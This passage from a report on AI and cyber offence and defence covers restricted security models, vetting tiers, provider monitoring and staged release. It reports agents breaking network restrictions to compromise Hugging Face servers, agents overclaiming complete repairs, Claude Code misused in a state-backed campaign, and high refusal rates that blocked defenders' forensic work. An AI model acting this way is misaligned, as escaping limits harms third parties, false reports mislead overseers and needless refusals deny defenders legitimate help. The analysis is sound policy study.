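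Happe and colleagues' argument is strongest for frameworks that anyone can download, because the user can change the model, remove the safeguards and choose the network. It is weaker for hosted agents. Researchers could test the argument directly by giving one framework to novices and experts, repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, and recording how much the results varied and how far the damage could spread.

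### Published tools as training data

Deleting a framework's code from GitHub doesn't change models that have already been trained on it, and users can keep an open-weight model indefinitely. In IBM's essay on offensive security, Patrick Fussell points out that public code, blog posts and conference recordings about attack techniques can all become training data. People who never saw the original material can then get help from a model trained on it.

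Fussell gives no measurements to support this opinion, but one of Anthropic's tests is consistent with it. botwerks' *claude's getting better at evil* (2026) quotes the company's account of how Sonnet 4.5 recognised a publicly known flaw and wrote code to exploit it "without needing to look it up". This shows that the model had useful knowledge, but that knowledge may have come from a description of the flaw rather than a published exploit.

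In the Hermes session, the agent searched GitHub for recent exploits and downloaded them instead of writing its own, so public copies still matter. A model may have no information about a flaw discovered after its training, so removing an exploit early could slow an agent down until someone posts another copy. Withdrawing a program that has been public for years is less likely to help, because the model may already have learned the technique.

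The effect of withdrawing a tool also depends on how much engineering went into it. A programmer with a coding agent could probably rebuild a small framework like Cochise even if no model had trained on the original. Cobalt Strike has had years of testing and improvements and would be much harder to reproduce, so withdrawing a program like that would hinder attackers more.

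## Restricted models: access checks at the model provider

An attacker with an ordinary coding agent and a strong model can do much of what an attack framework does, so limits on the model may matter more than limits on the framework. A company that runs a model on its own servers can vet its customers, as Fortra does with buyers of Cobalt Strike, and monitor how they use the model. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began offering their strongest security models on these terms.

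### Anthropic's Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but didn't offer it to the public. Happe and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen the model complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything comparable. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The programme began with nearly 50 partners, and Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reports that Anthropic later invited about 150 more.

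The US government has also affected who can use these models. Announcements on *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for the latest version, show that its predecessor, Mythos 5, was unavailable for a time. Anthropic later announced the end of export controls on Mythos 5 and, with the government's approval, restored access for some US organisations. Export rules exempt free code, but they can evidently apply to a model that nobody can download.

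By November 2026, Anthropic was restricting what customers could do with its model more than access to the model itself. Claude Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Claude Fable 5.2 use the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block or limit risky work. Ordinary customers can still have a Claude model review code or fix known flaws. Security professionals who need more can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers.

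| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | What Anthropic checks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity or business registration, and a description of the work | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, exploit development | Organisations, with up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of professional testing and stricter security | Two weeks, but longer at present |
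| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, with up to 25 users | The above, plus authority to test such systems; the US government takes part in the review | None |

A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation can still qualify for Red Team Access. It needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a client reference or similar proof of recent work.

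Anthropic forbids some activities in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. It normally keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse, though some customers have exemptions. It can narrow or withdraw access if it sees a policy violation.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI introduced its own scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes plans to extend it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August OpenAI divided the scheme, by then part of a programme called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals for defensive work. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing and exploit development, and includes models specially trained for security.

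Individuals can apply only for Blue. OpenAI requires them to have a paid plan, prove their identity and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations may have to describe their security work and the systems they will use. OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen security more widely, and a large contract doesn't guarantee approval.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models completed requests for advanced offensive work, such as combining several exploits, in each access tier. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of these requests for ordinary customers and 2.0% for Blue customers. GPT-5.6 Cyber, which is available only in Red, completed 95.0%. Blue access therefore makes almost no difference to this kind of work, though it does remove filters that can get in the way of routine defence.

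On 5 November OpenAI added a third level of control by releasing GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers, who need separate approval. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that the model produced working exploits for 948 known Linux flaws, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same test software. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber's hacking ability "Critical", up from "High" for GPT-5.6 Cyber.

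### Compared with licensed software

| Stage | Licensed program, such as Cobalt Strike | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The supplier checks the buyer | The provider checks the user and can allow some kinds of work but not others |
| Delivery | The customer receives a working copy | The customer sends requests to the provider's servers |
| Piracy | Criminals can remove the licence check and run the program offline | There is no copy to crack unless someone steals the model itself |
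| Monitoring | The supplier often learns of misuse from a victim's machine | The provider can examine requests and answers |
| Revocation | The supplier can't switch off cracked copies | The provider can close an account immediately |
| Ways around the checks | A cracked copy or another framework | A stolen or resold account, or an open-weight model |

Some ARTEX users and the amateur who breached 14 companies have already used stolen access to AI models. A stolen Red Team or Daybreak Red account would be far more useful to an attacker than an ordinary account, which still has the usual safeguards.

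Both companies have therefore made approved accounts harder to steal. Anthropic requires Red Team customers to use company-controlled devices and to have carried out background checks. OpenAI requires physical keys, which stop a thief who has only a password, but Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* describes a trade-off for automated work. If every request needs the key, someone must be there to use it, but if one sign-in covers many requests, a thief can steal the session afterward.

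An approved customer might also sell access. OpenAI forbids resale, and its contract requires customers, except some government bodies, to cover third parties' claims when someone uses their credentials in breach of the terms. That liability gives a legitimate company a strong reason to guard its account, but it won't deter a criminal who used a false identity. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

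Vetting customers also doesn't ensure that the model will behave safely, even when nobody lies to get access. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents running with reduced safeguards. While looking for solutions to a benchmark, the agents broke out of their network restrictions and compromised servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

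Open-weight models are the hardest problem for access checks, because their users don't need an account. Sam Rubin of Unit 42 told Sabin that these models were "getting close to frontier-level capabilities". If so, attackers who are denied access to hosted models could turn to open-weight ones, just as they could turn to Sliver during the campaign against Cobalt Strike.

### Catching an attack at the provider

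Anthropic's November 2025 report on a Chinese state-backed campaign shows that a provider can detect misuse of its models. In mid-September, the company noticed suspicious activity by Claude Code users. Over about ten days, it investigated the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected.

The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack. Choosing a target or approving the theft of data takes little time but may matter a great deal, so the people's contribution to the attacks' success may have been larger than 10 to 20%.

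Anthropic could connect attacks on unrelated organisations because the same group of users requested them all. A bank that noticed the intruders would have seen only the attack on itself.

Even so, Anthropic caught the group only after it had broken into some of its targets. Monitoring can also miss attacks. The amateur's attacks, for example, came to light because the owner of a hijacked server found the amateur's files. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a rented machine, no model provider can notice the attack.

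### What defenders gain and lose

Mozilla credits Mythos Preview with 271 fixes in version 150 of its Firefox browser. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) puts this at roughly ten times the number found with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anyone who installs the update gets the fixes. We can't tell how many attacks the fixes prevented, since criminals might never have found most of the flaws.

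One round of fixes is also not enough. In November OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had found another 81 Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Some may have been in code written since version 150, but Mozilla would probably still benefit from access to each new model.

Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that the bottleneck is now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them. Many partners also use Mythos Preview to write patches, but customers still have to install them.

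Restricted models can help testers too. A SpecterOps executive, quoted in OpenAI's August announcement, said GPT-5.6 Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of intermittent effort. This is a customer's endorsement in a product launch, so it doesn't show how typical the result was.

Safeguards hurt the defenders whose requests they block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. After a breach at Hugging Face, safeguards blocked the company's forensic work, so it turned to an open-weight model. Forensic work often involves giving a model the intruder's commands and malware, which can closely resemble a request for help with an attack.

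Approval schemes are meant to solve this, but they only help people who apply in advance. Anthropic's two-day target is reasonable for a planned project but far too slow for a company with an intruder in its network. One group using ARTEX gained privileged access in under three hours. Many small organisations will first learn that they need approval during an emergency. An open-weight model can help them then, and losing that help is one of the drawbacks of restricting such models.

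### Attack and repair on unpublished flaws

Giving a model to defenders first makes most sense if it would otherwise help attackers more than defenders. Heldt and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with five pieces of vulnerable software whose flaws had no published solutions, so that agents couldn't look up the answers. The researchers had investigated the flaws in four of them and built the fifth themselves. Seven combinations of model and agent framework had up to three hours for each task. Fixed tests, rather than another language model, scored each exploit or repair from 0 to 1.

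| Software | Average attack score | Average repair score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| B | 0.324 | 0.379 |
| C | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| D0 | 0.333 | 0.000 |
| D1 | 0.603 | 0.083 |

Repair scored higher in two cases and attack in three. The scores aren't directly comparable because a repair also has to keep the program working, so the table doesn't show that attacking is easier in general. On 209 published flaws, GPT-5.5 exploited 201 and repaired 178. The older GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 161 and repaired 175, but its difference was statistically inconclusive.

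Repairs often didn't last. In a separate experiment, an attacking agent could read the defending agent's patch and respond to it. The attacker won 115 of the 117 rounds in which the defender had changed the code. However, a repair that broke the program also counted as a win for the attacker, and the researchers reviewed only five rounds in detail, so many of the 115 wins may have come from bad patches rather than clever attacks. The researchers also ran 524 checks after a defender had stopped the original exploit, and another exploit still worked in 92 of them (18%).

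Defenders may not realise that a repair has failed. On the unpublished flaws, agents claimed a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but 9 of those repairs scored below full marks. An organisation with early access therefore needs people who can test the patches, or it may waste the extra time installing bad ones.

The study also suggests that restricted access may not keep attackers far behind. Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a later version of a model used in the Cairn attacks, averaged an attack score of 0.593, almost the same as the 0.600 for Anthropic's Opus 5. GPT-5.6 Sol and an OpenAI system used through Daybreak Blue each scored only 0.133. The researchers chose software in their own areas of expertise, so the ranking might differ for other software.

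### A model of the release decision

Landolt and colleagues treat the release of a new AI model as a game between a lab, a defender and an attacker. The lab moves first and can release the model to everyone, give it to the defender for a chosen period before the attacker gets it, or withhold it from both. The defender then tries to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, while the attacker tries to find the same flaw and write an exploit. Each has a certain chance of completing a step in a given week.

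Once the attacker has a working exploit, each week of attacks costs the defender an amount proportional to the share of machines without the patch. That share falls to zero about nine weeks after the patch ships. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. The lab's payoff is:

defender's welfare − (cost of delay per week × weeks the attacker goes without the new model)

An equal improvement can favour the attacker because the defender has more steps to complete. If a step has a probability *p* of success each week, it takes 1/*p* weeks on average. The paper gives an attacker with Mythos Preview a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% weekly chance of writing an exploit, so an attack takes an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies this calculation to four situations with one flaw, in which anyone without Mythos Preview uses Claude Opus 4.6.

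| Who has Mythos Preview | Exploit ready | Patch shipped | Who finishes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 1.5 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Attacker, by 3.1 weeks |
| Defender only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks | Defender, by 1.5 weeks |
| Attacker only | 7.1 weeks | 13.2 weeks | Attacker, by 6.1 weeks |

These averages leave out the attacker's option of studying a shipped patch to work out the flaw. The full game includes that option. When there are two flaws in the full game, the lab does best by giving the defender a 24-week head start. Compared with immediate public release, this saves the defender the equivalent of about three and a half weeks of attacks on completely unpatched machines.

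Giving defenders early access works best when the new model is much better than the one attackers already have and the losses from delay aren't too large. Withholding the model from everyone does worse because it gives defenders no advantage. Landolt and colleagues repeated the calculation using different success rates for four successive pairs of models, and early access for defenders was best in 80 to 95% of the runs, depending on the pair.

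The success rates are estimates that five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, made from test results. Varying the rates shows how disagreement among the five affects the result, but not how a shared mistake would. The harm from delay is also unknown. Landolt and colleagues therefore present the result as support for a head start, but not specifically for one of 24 weeks.

The most important assumption is that attackers stay a generation behind for as long as the lab wants. The game has only one lab, no stolen accounts and no rival models. Happe and colleagues report that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which has comparable capabilities, in the same month. Safeguards may have kept attackers from making full use of GPT-5.5. But if attackers get an equivalent model two weeks into a 24-week head start, the approved defender is soon back in the second row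 of the table, while the lab continues to lose from the delay.

Anthropic eventually released a version of the same model to the public with stronger safeguards, an option the game also leaves out. That option lowers the cost of delay, because the company can sell the model for other work in the meantime.

### Who decides who may defend themselves

The game has a single defender, who always gets the model first, but Anthropic and OpenAI have to choose among thousands of defenders. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, welcomes the head start for large companies but objects that the open-source projects those companies depend on don't have corporate defence budgets. If attackers obtain an equivalent model, a volunteer who maintains one of these projects without approved access is six weeks behind, as in the last row of the table.

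Anthropic has partly answered this objection by letting open-source maintainers and independent researchers apply for Defense Access. The program can help them confirm a reported flaw, but individuals can't apply for the tier that covers exploit development. Someone refused by one company can try the other or use an open-weight model, so neither company has complete control.

The choice of suppliers is still narrow. Happe and colleagues found that American for-profit companies made up over 52% of the suppliers in a May 2026 ranking by the model marketplace OpenRouter, and Chinese companies more than 35%. A hospital in Kenya or Brazil may therefore depend on a foreign company's judgement of whether it deserves the best tools, and on that company's government. For example, when Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5, US organisations got it first.

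Developer Simon Willison defended the restriction on the day Anthropic announced it, accepting in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026) that the software industry needed time to prepare. One can agree with him about the delay and still object to how the companies choose who benefits from it. They could publish how many applicants they reject, from which countries and for what reasons, and let an outside body hear appeals, all without giving attackers access to the model.
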